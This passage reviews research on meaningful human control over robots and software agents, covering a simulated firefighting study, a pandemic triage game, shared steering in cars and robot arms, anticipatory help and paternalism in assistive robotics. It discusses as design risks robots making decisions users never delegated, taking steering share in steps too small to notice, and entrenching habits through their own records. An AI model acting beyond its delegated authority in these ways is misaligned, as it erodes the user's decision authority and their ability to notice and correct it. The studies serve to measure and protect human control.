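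The researchers asked a focus group of five experts on meaningful human control about these measures. Two of them said that the hit rate matters and the true discovery rate does not, because an operator who takes back a decision unnecessarily is still the one deciding. The whole group thought that the reason for a miss was important. An operator who misses a decision because the robot sends too many messages needs a better robot, while one who has never seen such a fire needs training. One expert asked whether responsibility should pass to the designer if the operator could not have known that the decision was sensitive.

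In a home, "false alarm" is a misleading name. An owner who takes back the decision about which mug to use has made no mistake, even if everyone surveyed considered that choice trivial. Frequent false alarms suggest that the division of decisions between robot and owner is wrong for that person.

The hit rate also excludes the decisions that the robot hands to the operator. If a robot hands over 99 of 100 sensitive decisions and the operator overlooks the one it keeps, the hit rate is zero, even though the operator made 99% of the sensitive decisions. Researchers should therefore report the number of misses as well as the rate.

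### Seventy-two people in a simulated fire

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested the idea with 72 people and two simulated firefighting robots. Participants played one game of up to 15 minutes with each robot, supervising it as it searched 14 offices on a two-dimensional map for victims and fires.

The researchers built the formulas with the help of expert firefighters and a survey of 54 people. For sending a firefighter in to rescue a critically injured victim, the sensitivity score was:

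6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold − 0.48 if the victim is near the source of the fire

In a hot building with 40 minutes left and a victim far from the source, the score is 6.47 − 2 = 4.47. With 20 minutes left, it rises to 5.47.

The people surveyed had also said how comfortable they would be with a machine making each decision. On average, they went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a score of 4.2. The researchers set one robot to hand decisions scoring above 3.5 to the participant, and the other to hand over only those above 5.0. At 40 minutes, the first robot would ask the participant whether to send in a firefighter, while the second would decide for itself. At 20 minutes, both would ask.

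Both robots told the participant the score, the options and who would decide. One group received only this information. Another also saw how much each feature, such as the temperature, had contributed to the score. The last group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

| | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions passed to the participant | 71% | 19% |
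| Trust in the robot's ability (0–7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Trust in the robot's morality (0–7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Overall control score | 51% | 47% |

The differences in moral trust and control were statistically significant, but the difference in trust in the robot's ability was not. Participants also said they agreed more with how the less autonomous robot divided the decisions, and they overruled it less often.

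Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer to be more involved. But only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one passed nearly four times as large a share of the decisions to people as the other did. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. It is perhaps more important that the other 34 noticed no difference, because people who cannot tell that they have lost decisions are unlikely to object.

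Participants seldom overruled the more autonomous robot when it mattered. On average, they took back only 27% of the decisions it kept with a score of 4.2 or higher, even though they had a button for doing so and could see a message about each decision and the robot's own sensitivity score.

Participants who saw an explanation of the consequences took more decisions back, and with the more autonomous robot they did so more often as the score rose above 4.1. In the other two groups, the rate stayed roughly flat, so people were about as likely to leave a grave decision with the robot as a milder one. The overall association between the kind of explanation and people's interventions was weak, at 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1.

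None of the explanations had a detectable effect on trust, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the one thing they changed. Designers should still be careful with the result, because the researchers wrote the lists of consequences by hand before the experiment. A real robot would have to produce them during a fire, and an explanation that left out an important consequence could steer the operator's decision.

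### A score that depends on the weakest part

The overall control score in the fire experiment combined five measurements:

- how much control participants felt they had
- how well they answered questions about the situation when the game paused
- how well they answered questions about the robot's behaviour
- how often they intervened, or held back, correctly
- how morally responsible they held themselves and the robot

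The researchers converted each result to a number between 0 and 1 and took the lowest as the final score. This makes sense if one serious weakness is enough to undermine control, since an operator who understands everything but cannot intervene is not in control.

But because the final score is the lowest of the separate scores, it can understate an improvement. Suppose someone scores 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, for a final score of 0.3. If a better explanation raises the fourth score from 0.3 to 0.7, the final score rises only to 0.4, because the third score is now the lowest. Something like this may be why explaining the consequences changed what participants did without detectably changing their overall score. The experts in the earlier focus group had advised looking at all the separate scores for much the same reason. Understanding of the robot was most often the lowest score, in 39%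 of cases.

The fourth measurement also reflects the designers' opinion. The less autonomous robot kept no decisions above 3.5, so its supervisors had no sensitive ones to miss. Supervisors of the more autonomous robot lost marks whenever they left it a decision between 4.2 and 5.0. This scoring rule may explain part of the small gap between 51% and 47%.

The rule is fair if 4.2 is the right threshold, because people have more control when the robot keeps fewer sensitive decisions. But a participant who considered a decision rated 4.5 and deliberately left it to the robot scored lower for using their own judgement. Verhagen and colleagues accept that their threshold is subjective. A measure of decision authority should not penalise people for knowingly delegating a decision, and it needs some way to distinguish that from overlooking the decision.

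### Feeling in control, following rules and acting on one's values

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) kept different kinds of control separate. Subjective control is a person's experience of being in control. Normative control is the person's ability to make the team follow outside rules, such as medical guidelines. Moral control is the ability to make the team act on the person's own moral values.

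Twenty-one people without medical training played a doctor in a pandemic. They had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with only three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Everyone first did this alone, then worked with a software agent in three ways, in random order:

- The agent gave information and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant handed some patients over to the agent. The agent returned those it found hard to rank against each other, and alerted the participant when a shortage of beds forced it to give a patient less care.
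- The agent decided about all the patients, using the guidelines and values that the participant had stated beforehand.

The second design reverses the arrangement in the simulated fire, because the person chooses what to delegate and the software can hand it back.

Participants' ratings of their control did not differ significantly between the designs, even though the agent made every decision in one of them. In that design, participants reported less moral strain, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved. A questionnaire about control can therefore fail to detect that an agent is making all the decisions, even when people respond to the change in other ways. Some questions were also ambiguous. For example, a participant could agree that the right patients had received care without having influenced who received it.

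To measure normative control, a former ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience judged whether each decision complied with the guidelines, and only 54% did. Compliance was highest when the participant and the agent divided the patients, and second highest when the agent gave advice. When the agent decided alone, it complied about as often as participants had without help. Participants always worked alone first, so practice may account for some of the improvement in later rounds.

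Compliance with guidelines is weak evidence of control, because a robot could follow every guideline while its operator had no way to intervene, and people in control may break a rule for a good reason. The nurse had judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free, so a participant who saved the last intensive care bed for someone sicker might count as breaking the guidelines. Van den Bosch and colleagues think some participants did this.

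The measure of moral control failed. After the first round, participants said whether a patient's age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. The researchers then scored each decision +1 if it matched these values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated. Average scores were close to zero in every design, including the round in which participants made every decision themselves.

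The agent nevertheless acted on those answers. It gave each patient 1 to 3 points for symptom severity, then added or subtracted up to 1 point for fitness and the four social factors. Patients with at least 3 points went to intensive care and those with at least 2 to a ward, if there was room. In the researchers' example, a participant gives priority to patients who are older, female, married or in a caring profession. An unmarried 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness then gets 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points, so the agent sends him home, although his symptoms alone would have qualified him for a ward.

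A patient could thus miss out on a hospital bed because of a few quick answers to abstract questions, although those answers didn't predict what participants chose when they saw the patients. The researchers suspect that their questions were too simple to make people reflect. Any robot that takes its owner's values from a form when they first switch it on might likewise follow the form and still decide differently from the owner.

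### When people's feelings and actions disagree

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) looked for behavioural signs of how much control people felt they had. If such signs existed, a robot could monitor them without interrupting people with a questionnaire.

Twenty-four drivers each used a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. The car drove at a fixed speed and overtook slower traffic on a country road. On each automated run, it failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning, so the driver had to intervene.

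The drivers used two kinds of steering. In shared control, the driver and the car turned the wheel together, as a person and a robot arm do under ordinary blending. In traded control, the car gave up the steering completely once the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually took it back after the driver had eased off for more than a second. With shared control, drivers reacted faster to the failure and kept a larger time gap from the motorcyclist.

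After each run, drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The researchers had based most of the statements on the four properties of meaningful human control and predicted 15 links between the ratings and behaviour. They found only one: the less the driver and the car pushed against each other, the more the driver felt that the car understood their intentions.

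The car followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance and never adapted to the driver, so George and colleagues infer that careful tuning may be enough to make people feel understood. The feeling has some basis. Several drivers linked it to a wheel that offered little resistance or handed over control immediately, and a wheel that is easy to overrule does leave a driver with more practical power. But low conflict can also mean that the driver has given in, as with the robot arm that added drag when its user disagreed.

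Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control. One possible reason is that a late reaction requires a larger turn of the wheel, which makes the driver's own contribution more obvious. Complacency is another possible reason, but it fits the data less well, because drivers using shared control felt more in control and also reacted faster. In either case, adjusting a car to raise drivers' ratings of their control might slow their reactions.

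The researchers describe the study as a first trial of the method. They tested one group of students and researchers, and averaged most behaviour over whole runs of about 100 seconds. Drivers' comments suggest that their sense of control depends on particular moments, such as when the wheel turns against them, which an average can hide.

### What each measure misses

No single measure from these studies would show that a person has decision authority over a robot:

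| Measure | Used by | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of felt control | Van den Bosch and colleagues, George and colleagues | It may stay the same when software takes over every decision, or rise when people react late |
| Share of sensitive decisions taken back | Verhagen and colleagues | It depends on who defines "sensitive", and counts deliberate delegation as a miss |
| Lowest of several scores | Verhagen and colleagues | It can hide an improvement in one part of control |
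| Compliance with guidelines | Van den Bosch and colleagues | Software can comply without any human influence |
| Agreement with stated values | Van den Bosch and colleagues | People's answers may not match what they would choose in the situation |
| Conflict between the person's force and the machine's | George and colleagues | It falls when the machine yields, but also when the person gives up |

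The hit rate is the closest measure of practical power because it shows how often people step in when the machine has kept a decision that should be theirs. Whether they can then carry out that decision still has to be measured separately.

Much of this research used simulations or software agents instead of robots. The firefighting robots were icons on a map, the triage agent had no body and the car was simulated in a headset. The Lego and coloured-piece experiments used real robots, but in the main coloured-piece study the experimenter manually identified what each participant was doing. None of the studies specifically recruited people who depend on a robot in daily life.

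This probably makes control look easier than it is. In the simulated fire, a participant could take back a decision by clicking a button. With a real robot arm, the tea may already be half poured by the time the person has read the message, and their hand may be busy with the joystick. However, people might watch more carefully if a mistake could burn them.

A better test for collaborative robots would let the user, rather than the designer, decide which decisions are sensitive and which are trivial. Before a session, the user would list the decisions they want to make. One person might list only choices about medicine and food, while another might add how the robot arm moves. Researchers would then count how many of the listed decisions reached the user, how many the robot made without the user noticing, and how often the user got what they chose.

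The triage study shows why the list alone would not be enough, since people can't foresee every situation and may answer abstract questions carelessly. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest reconstructing a situation afterwards and asking the person to decide again while an interviewer questions them. With a robot arm, this could reveal decisions the user had never thought to list, such as whether the arm should move their medicine box to reach the cup.

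## Respecting a person's autonomy when the robot anticipates their wishes

Most of the robot arm's failures at the kitchen table began with a wrong prediction. Suppose instead that its software has a year's record of its user's breakfasts and correctly predicts every morning that she will want tea. The arm puts a cup in front of her before she touches the joystick, so she always gets what she would have chosen without making the choice herself.

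### Why a correct prediction is not a choice

Anyone with enough evidence can predict what a person will do, rightly or wrongly, but only someone with authority over a matter can settle it by making a choice. Even if an election forecaster knew for certain how a particular citizen would vote, the forecaster would have no right to fill in that citizen's ballot.

The same reasoning applies to the arm. If the woman has authority over her breakfast, what she drinks is undecided until she chooses or lets someone else choose. An arm that acts on a prediction alone makes the decision before she has done either, even if she is happy with the result.

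When a robot arm serves a woman tea because it predicts she will want it, she loses some practical advantages of choosing. She might have considered something missing from the record, such as a sore throat, or acted out of character. Once the tea is on the table, she has to decide whether to send it back, which would take effort and waste a cup. Nobody can check afterwards whether the prediction was right, because the arm acted before she had made a choice to compare it with.

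The arm is not entitled to decide for her just because she would get the same tea. She may lose almost nothing of value, and plenty of people would be glad never to think about tea again, but that is a reason for her to hand the decision over.

### The assistant who acts unasked

A human assistant who has worked for the woman for ten years might also put out her tea every morning without being asked, and few people would say that this wrongs her. Yet if acting on a correct prediction takes a decision away from someone, the assistant seems to take one away from her too.

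If a neighbour who had watched the same breakfasts through the window let himself in and made the tea, she would be right to object, even though he predicted her wishes as accurately as the assistant does. She could also object if the assistant cancelled her sister's visit, even if she would have cancelled it herself that afternoon. The predictions are equally good in all three cases, but she has given permission only for the assistant to make tea.

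Prediction still helps the assistant use that permission well. The assistant needs it to judge when to put the kettle on, and an assistant who kept guessing wrong would soon lose the permission.

The woman may never have given this permission in words. With a human assistant, her silence is fairly good evidence of consent, because complaining is easy and the assistant would probably notice a reluctant look. With a robot arm, her silence might only mean that she can't find the setting. Designers should therefore have the robot ask for permission at least once.

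In an emergency, the robot may act without permission. If a cup of hot tea is sliding towards a person's lap, the robot's arm may catch it because there is no time to ask, the harm would be serious, and the person is still free to do what they like with the tea.

### What makes anticipation legitimate

The comparison with the assistant suggests five conditions for a robot that acts before its user has asked.

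The user must have delegated the decision beforehand and understood what she was delegating. Buying the robot is not enough, and neither is permission from a relative.

The delegation should also have clear limits. "Make tea on weekday mornings" is clear, whereas "help with breakfast" might or might not include giving tablets. An end date helps too, because people forget what they agreed to. After a month, the arm could ask whether to carry on.

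When a robot acts on a wish it anticipates, the person needs notice while she can still say no. It would be enough for the robot to say "making tea" before it turns on the kettle. If she can easily undo an action, such as opening the curtains, seeing the result may be enough.

Undoing the action should be easy, and a designer who considers only the total effort will set this standard too low. Suppose asking for a drink costs the user one unit of effort, the arm guesses right nine times in ten, and rejecting a wrong drink costs u. Without anticipation she spends one unit every morning. With it, she spends nothing on nine mornings, and on the tenth she rejects the drink and asks for another. Her average cost is:

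0.1 × (u + 1)

This is less than 1 whenever u is below 9. An arm could therefore make refusing nearly nine times as hard as asking and still save her effort on average, but it would discourage her from refusing. A better rule is that rejecting the robot's help should take no more effort than asking for it, so if she can ask for tea with one word, she should be able to send it back with one.

Finally, she must be able to change her mind about the arrangement as well as about a single cup. She should not need to give a reason for withdrawing the permission, and the arm should stop and ask after several refusals in a row.

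These conditions can partly compensate for one another. Shredding a newspaper is irreversible, for example, but an owner can still delegate it with a specific enough instruction, such as "shred newspapers more than a week old".

### Reflective endorsement and the support of others

Permission counts for less if the person who gave it was not really deciding for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, some influences make "a mockery of our authority to determine our own actions", while others are an ordinary part of deciding, and the difference between them is "extremely elusive".

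In his early work, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people act autonomously when they are moved by a desire that they want to be moved by. A smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette after dinner but also want not to act on that desire. A robot arm trained on her past behaviour would correctly predict that she will reach for the packet, and would bring it to her. It would then be helping her act on a desire she usually follows but does not endorse. To respect autonomy in Frankfurt's sense, a robot therefore needs information about which desires people want to act on, and they will often have to provide it.

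Critics replied that a desire about a desire might itself come from outside the person, and would then need endorsement from a further desire, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt eventually appealed to people's satisfaction with their motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Engineers can't infer this satisfaction from joystick input, because people also stop pushing against the robot's arm when they give up.

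In a 1988 book, Gerald Dworkin treated autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. Manipulation and deception threaten that capacity even when the person ends up content. On this view, the woman need not endorse every cup of tea, but she must be able to reconsider the habit and change it. The robot should therefore show her which habits it is acting on and let her edit them.

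Philosophers also disagree about whether autonomy depends on the content of a person's values. Some accept any values that people adopt on their own, while others require the capacity to revise one's values in the light of reasonable ones (Reath, 1998, *Autonomy, ethical*). The more permissive view is safer for a home robot to follow, because the stricter one would give authority to whoever decided which values are reasonable.

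Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people become and remain autonomous with the help of others. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) describe autonomy as a continuum shaped by a person's social surroundings and argue that good care always promotes it as far as possible. For example, someone who directs three caregivers may have more control over their own life than someone who struggles alone with a robot arm.

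In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) want designers of assistive technology to consider explicitly who holds power. A summary of their paper on the website a11y-paradise reports that users often wanted both more individual control and stronger collective support, and that the same help could empower or oppress them depending on whether they set the terms.

On a relational account, therefore, autonomy depends on more than the user and the robot. Suppose a care agency halves its visits because the woman now has a robot arm. She may sincerely endorse each thing the arm does for her, because her only alternative is to go without. The arm would pass Frankfurt's test at every meal, even though the change as a whole had left her with less say over her life.

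### More help, shorter paths and a weaker sense of agency

Collier, Narayan and Admoni measured how people feel when a robot helps them towards the correct goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, 24 participants used a joystick to steer a Kinova arm towards a small can. The software was given only one goal, so it did not have to infer it. It blended its own direction with the participant's, giving its own a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, while the joystick set the speed. At a weight of 1, participants could still stop the arm by letting go of the joystick, but they could not steer it.

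Participants did not know the weights. After trying each of the five, they rated four statements, including one that the arm had moved "as if it was obeying my will". All four ratings fell as the robot's share rose. Most of the drop came between 0.25 and 0.75, since ratings did not differ significantly between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1.

The arm took shorter paths when the robot helped more. Across 120 reaches, the correlation between path length and the average agency rating was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer route. The blending weight, which sets how much the robot helps, affected both, so the correlation does not show that shorter paths by themselves make people feel less in control. In some reaches at high weights, the path was close to the shortest possible and the participant still rated their agency above neutral.

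Better inference alone would probably not restore the lost sense of agency, since the robot had the right goal throughout. But the researchers chose the can for the participants, so the study doesn't show how people feel when a robot chooses for them.

Participants could generally tell two weights apart when they differed by 0.2 or more, but at a difference of 0.1 most said the weights were equal. A system that raised its share of the steering by a tenth at a time might therefore take over most of it without the user noticing any single step. The researchers did not test gradual changes.

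In the second part of the study, participants grasped a water bottle and a golf ball on a tee while setting the weight themselves with a dial that always started at 0.5. In 53.6% of the 192 trials, the average weight was at or near 0.5. It was around 1 in another 20.3% of trials and 0 in 4.7%. In two-thirds of trials, the participant never changed the setting during the task.

Collier and colleagues started the dial at 0.5 to avoid pushing participants towards either extreme, but they acknowledge that this may have drawn them to the middle, so we can't conclude that people like to share control equally. They also suspect that using the dial during a task took too much attention. Starting half the participants at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8 would help to separate preference from the effect of the default. Until someone does this, a designer who adds such a dial should assume that its starting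 position will determine the setting for many users.

People can settle on a level of help if they are able to experiment. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, customised the assistance a robotic arm gave them, and all found a version they wanted to keep. Collier and colleagues note that people chose these versions over the best-performing one, even after trying it.

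Collier and colleagues also propose monitoring how much control a person feels without a questionnaire, by measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. The idea comes from the comparator model in cognitive science, which holds that people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they expected. Larger angles tended to go with lower agency ratings. An arm could calculate the angle continuously and reduce its own share of control whenever the angle grew.

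The angle is only a partial measure. The researchers think it reflects an immediate feeling of control rather than a considered judgement, but they compared it with survey answers, which capture judgement. The angle can also be zero when the person has no control over direction. At a weight of 1, the arm moves straight towards the can whichever way the person pushes, so the angle is zero if they happen to push towards the can.

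### Who programs a household robot

Sharing a joystick movement with software is different from letting a company's program or a hired operator loose in one's home. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of the same household robot and to rate their sense of agency from 1 to 5. A statistical model of the answers gives these predicted ratings:

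| Version of the robot | Acts autonomously | Third party involved | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | No | No | 3.4 |
| It learns from the user's demonstrations | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| It runs the manufacturer's program | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it remotely | No | Yes | 1.4 |

In the model, autonomous action lowers the rating by 0.87 points and the involvement of a third party lowers it by 2.00. When both are present, the rating falls by 1.89 points, which is 0.98 less than the sum of the two effects.

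The result suggests that people mind a robot acting by itself less than someone else deciding how it acts. Yang and colleagues conclude that users keep much of their sense of agency when they program the robot themselves, although a rating of 2.5 is still below the middle of the scale.

However, the versions differed in more than who wrote the program. Participants read that the manufacturer's version could start some chores without a command if it perceived a need. They also read that they could use a controller to take over the version that learned from them if they were dissatisfied with its behaviour. The learning version's higher rating might come from the teaching, the option to take over, or the lack of any mention that it could act without a command. A study of anticipation would need to vary these separately.

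Participants also ranked the robots for particular tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred the two autonomous versions. For feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother, they most often preferred to steer the robot themselves. That preference was strongest for preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medication after surgery. "I only trust myself here," one participant wrote. For both of these tasks, participants ranked the manufacturer's autonomous version last.

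The medication task shows a weakness of asking people to imagine such situations. Someone recovering from surgery may be unable to steer a robot to the kitchen, and a few participants doubted they could control it well. All 21 participants were aged 18 to 34, and 18 of them were women. Nearly all had some college education, and they had little experience with robots. They answered after watching a 90-second video and reading short descriptions. Yang and colleagues call for studies with working robots and with physically disabled people.

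### What disabled users have preferred

Early evidence from disabled users suggested that less effort does not guarantee more satisfaction. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a wheelchair-mounted arm for an hour or two a week over three weeks. Some controlled the arm manually, while others supervised it as it worked autonomously. Both groups took about the same time to finish tasks. The autonomous mode required significantly less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied. Manual users became faster and needed fewer commands, and they may have enjoyed getting better at it.

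Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, studied a robot that feeds people with a fork. Ten people with mobility impairments tried it in person, and eight others watched videos. In the least autonomous version, users chose how the fork picked up the food, how it approached their mouth and when. Other versions automated one of these choices. The researchers found no significant preference for a more autonomous robot, although participants with greater limitations rated the robot higher on questions about autonomy than participants with lesser limitations did.

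One participant with quadriplegia said, "I didn't like having it do step by step," and wanted to give one command and leave everything but the speed to the robot. The same person said, "Every little thing that I can do on my own is very important." These wishes are compatible, because someone can want to eat without another person's help and not care about the angle of the fork. Another participant estimated that manually steering a robot arm to eat one piece of fruit would take about 45 minutes, whereas the feeding robot took about a minute and a half.

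Newer work has moved from the laboratory to real meals. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* describes a robot that Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues developed with two men with quadriplegia. One had long been uncomfortable with others feeding him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". He died before the first trial in a home, and his friend continued the work.

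By default, this robot waits for the user between steps. The user can turn on "auto-continue" for individual steps, for example to have the fork approach once the camera detects their face. They can also pause the robot at any time, send it back or steer it directly. The user thus delegates each automatic step individually and can withdraw that delegation, much as the conditions for legitimate anticipation require.

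Five other disabled people and the second co-designer ate meals with the feeding robot in offices, a conference room and a cafeteria. They generally rated their control and independence higher than when a caregiver fed them, although a typical bite took between one minute and nearly two and a half. The co-designer then ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. When poor lighting made the face detection unreliable, he did not want the fork to approach by itself, so he steered it. He found a starting position from which a single button press would bring the fork to his mouth.

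He did not want control over everything. When the researchers discussed letting him adjust the robot's model of its surroundings, he replied, "Totally automate that. Just the thought of it makes my head hurt." He had also hoped to work while eating, but could not because the robot required his attention.

These studies are small, and the man who used the robot at home helped to design it and co-wrote the paper. Still, they are more useful than an average preference because they show that the same person may want to choose every bite, ignore the fork's angle and take over completely when the light is bad.

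### Help against a person's wishes

Robots for disabled people carry a particular risk of paternalism, in which someone interferes with a person's choices for that person's own good. Ghosh and colleagues say robot-mediated paternalism happens when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit its user, but the user doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it. Because a robot has no intentions of its own, they look for the source of the paternalism in how people designed and introduced the robot.

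In their example, María lives alone and has recently had a stroke. She refuses a nurse, and her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. She dislikes the idea. Imposing the robot on her would be paternalistic, and so would every alert it sent without her consent. Matthew may also be underestimating her because of her new impairments, which Ghosh and colleagues would call ableist paternalism. Yet María is at risk of another stroke. They leave open what should happen if María and Matthew cannot agree.

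A narrower arrangement might be acceptable to both. The robot could send an alert only after a fall, give María 30 seconds to cancel it, and ask her after a month whether to continue.

Even an accurate forecast that María would be grateful for the robot a year from now would not settle the dispute. People often come to accept what they have to live with, so her gratitude might be a result of having the robot imposed on her. Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care sometimes means overriding a decision, for example to keep someone with dementia safe. This could be justified if the person cannot make that decision at the time, but a physical disability is not evidence that they can't.

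*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot can erode a person's autonomy without overriding them. If its software overestimates the person's frailty, the robot may do things that they could do themselves. They then lose practice and confidence until the estimate becomes true. The robot may still score well in its evaluation, because tasks get done quickly and with little effort. If it is later withdrawn, the person may be less able to manage than before it arrived.

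Andriella and colleagues recommend measuring people's autonomy, confidence and skills over time. Their paper draws on expert workshops and existing literature, so it explains how these could decline but does not show how common such a decline is.

### Habits that the data hold in place

A robot's records can also turn a habit into something close to a rule. Suppose someone wants coffee on eight mornings out of ten and tea on the other two. The arm always makes coffee, because that is the likeliest choice. On three-quarters of the tea mornings, the person drinks the coffee anyway rather than ask for another cup. The number of mornings recorded as coffee is then:

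8 + 2 × 0.75 = 9.5

The software's estimate that the person wants coffee rises from 80% to 95%, although their taste hasn't changed. A designer who checked only the accuracy of its predictions would see an apparent improvement.

Andriella and colleagues warn that user models can be hard to correct, because people adapt to how the robot treats them and the software then learns from the adapted behaviour. To avoid this, the arm could wait for an instruction on some mornings and learn only from what the user asks for then. Recent choices could also count for more than old ones, so that someone who gives up coffee does not have to refuse it for weeks. Users should be able to see and delete the habits the robot has recorded. A full reset is especially important when the robot passes to a new owner, because it would otherwise keep acting on the previous owner's habits.

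### When robots change people's answers

In the coffee example, the person's taste stayed the same and only the record changed. Robots may also influence what people say they want, or even what they want. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) tested how far people go along with robots on a question without a clear right answer in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*

Each of 17 participants sat between two robotic heads and looked at 21 sets of pictures representing human values. For each set, they chose which of two words fitted better. The researchers had selected sets for which an earlier group found both words about equally suitable. The robots then announced their own choices, and participants could keep or change their answers.

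| Robots that disagreed with the participant | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Only the "value-aware" robot | 2.8% |
| Only the other robot | 1.0% |
| Both | 22.7% |

The "value-aware" robot linked its descriptions of pictures to human experience, for example by saying how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you. The other robot commented on features such as colours. Most participants could tell which robot was which, but they did not follow the value-aware one significantly more often. Agreement between the robots influenced participants far more than how well either robot seemed to understand people.

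The experiment doesn't show that anyone's values changed. Participants may have found the other word equally good, or yielded on a choice that hardly mattered to them. They were students and researchers from the building where the experiment took place, and the study had no comparison group with human partners.

The finding is still relevant to a home with several connected devices. If a robot arm and a smart speaker both suggest coffee, the user may take this as two opinions even though both suggestions come from the same record. Participants in the experiment also committed to an answer before the robots spoke, whereas a robot that anticipates a wish speaks or acts first, when the person may not yet have a view to defend. Designers could reduce this influence by having the robot wait for the person's answer before suggesting anything.

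A robot can influence a user without manipulating them. Andriella and colleagues accept influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for an informed refusal. A reminder to drink water can meet that standard if the user asked for it. The standard is not met if the robot suggests ordering a particular brand because the brand's maker paid the robot company.

### Wanting less control, and feeling in control

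People often have good reasons to leave decisions to a robot. They may be tired, with other people or not interested. Participants in the Lego experiment were happy to let a robot assign the jobs. A person who hands over a decision is still exercising authority, provided they can take it back.

Deciding what the robot should do is harder when someone wants to limit their own later choices. Suppose the smoker asks the arm each morning to refuse her cigarettes that evening, and each evening she asks for one. Frankfurt's account supports following the morning instruction, but doing so would deny her the freedom to change her mind. A delay that she chose in advance would resolve many such conflicts. If the arm waits 20 minutes before it complies, a craving may pass, whereas a considered change of mind probably won't. If she still asks after that, the arm should bring the packet, because nobody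 else has the authority to decide which request is really hers.

Trust can make people feel more in control without giving them more power. In the model by Yang and colleagues, trusting the third party adds 1.25 points to the user's sense of agency. This raises the score for the robot steered by a hired professional from 1.4 to 2.6, slightly above the score for the robot that learns from its user. Conversely, someone who lets a robot arm make tea every weekday may feel little control while it pours, even though they can end the arrangement just by saying so.

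Whether users feel in control still matters, because people may abandon an assistive device that makes them feel powerless. To test whether users actually have decision authority, a designer could ask them to change their minds halfway through a task, without signaling the change to the robot in advance, and see whether it follows their new choice.
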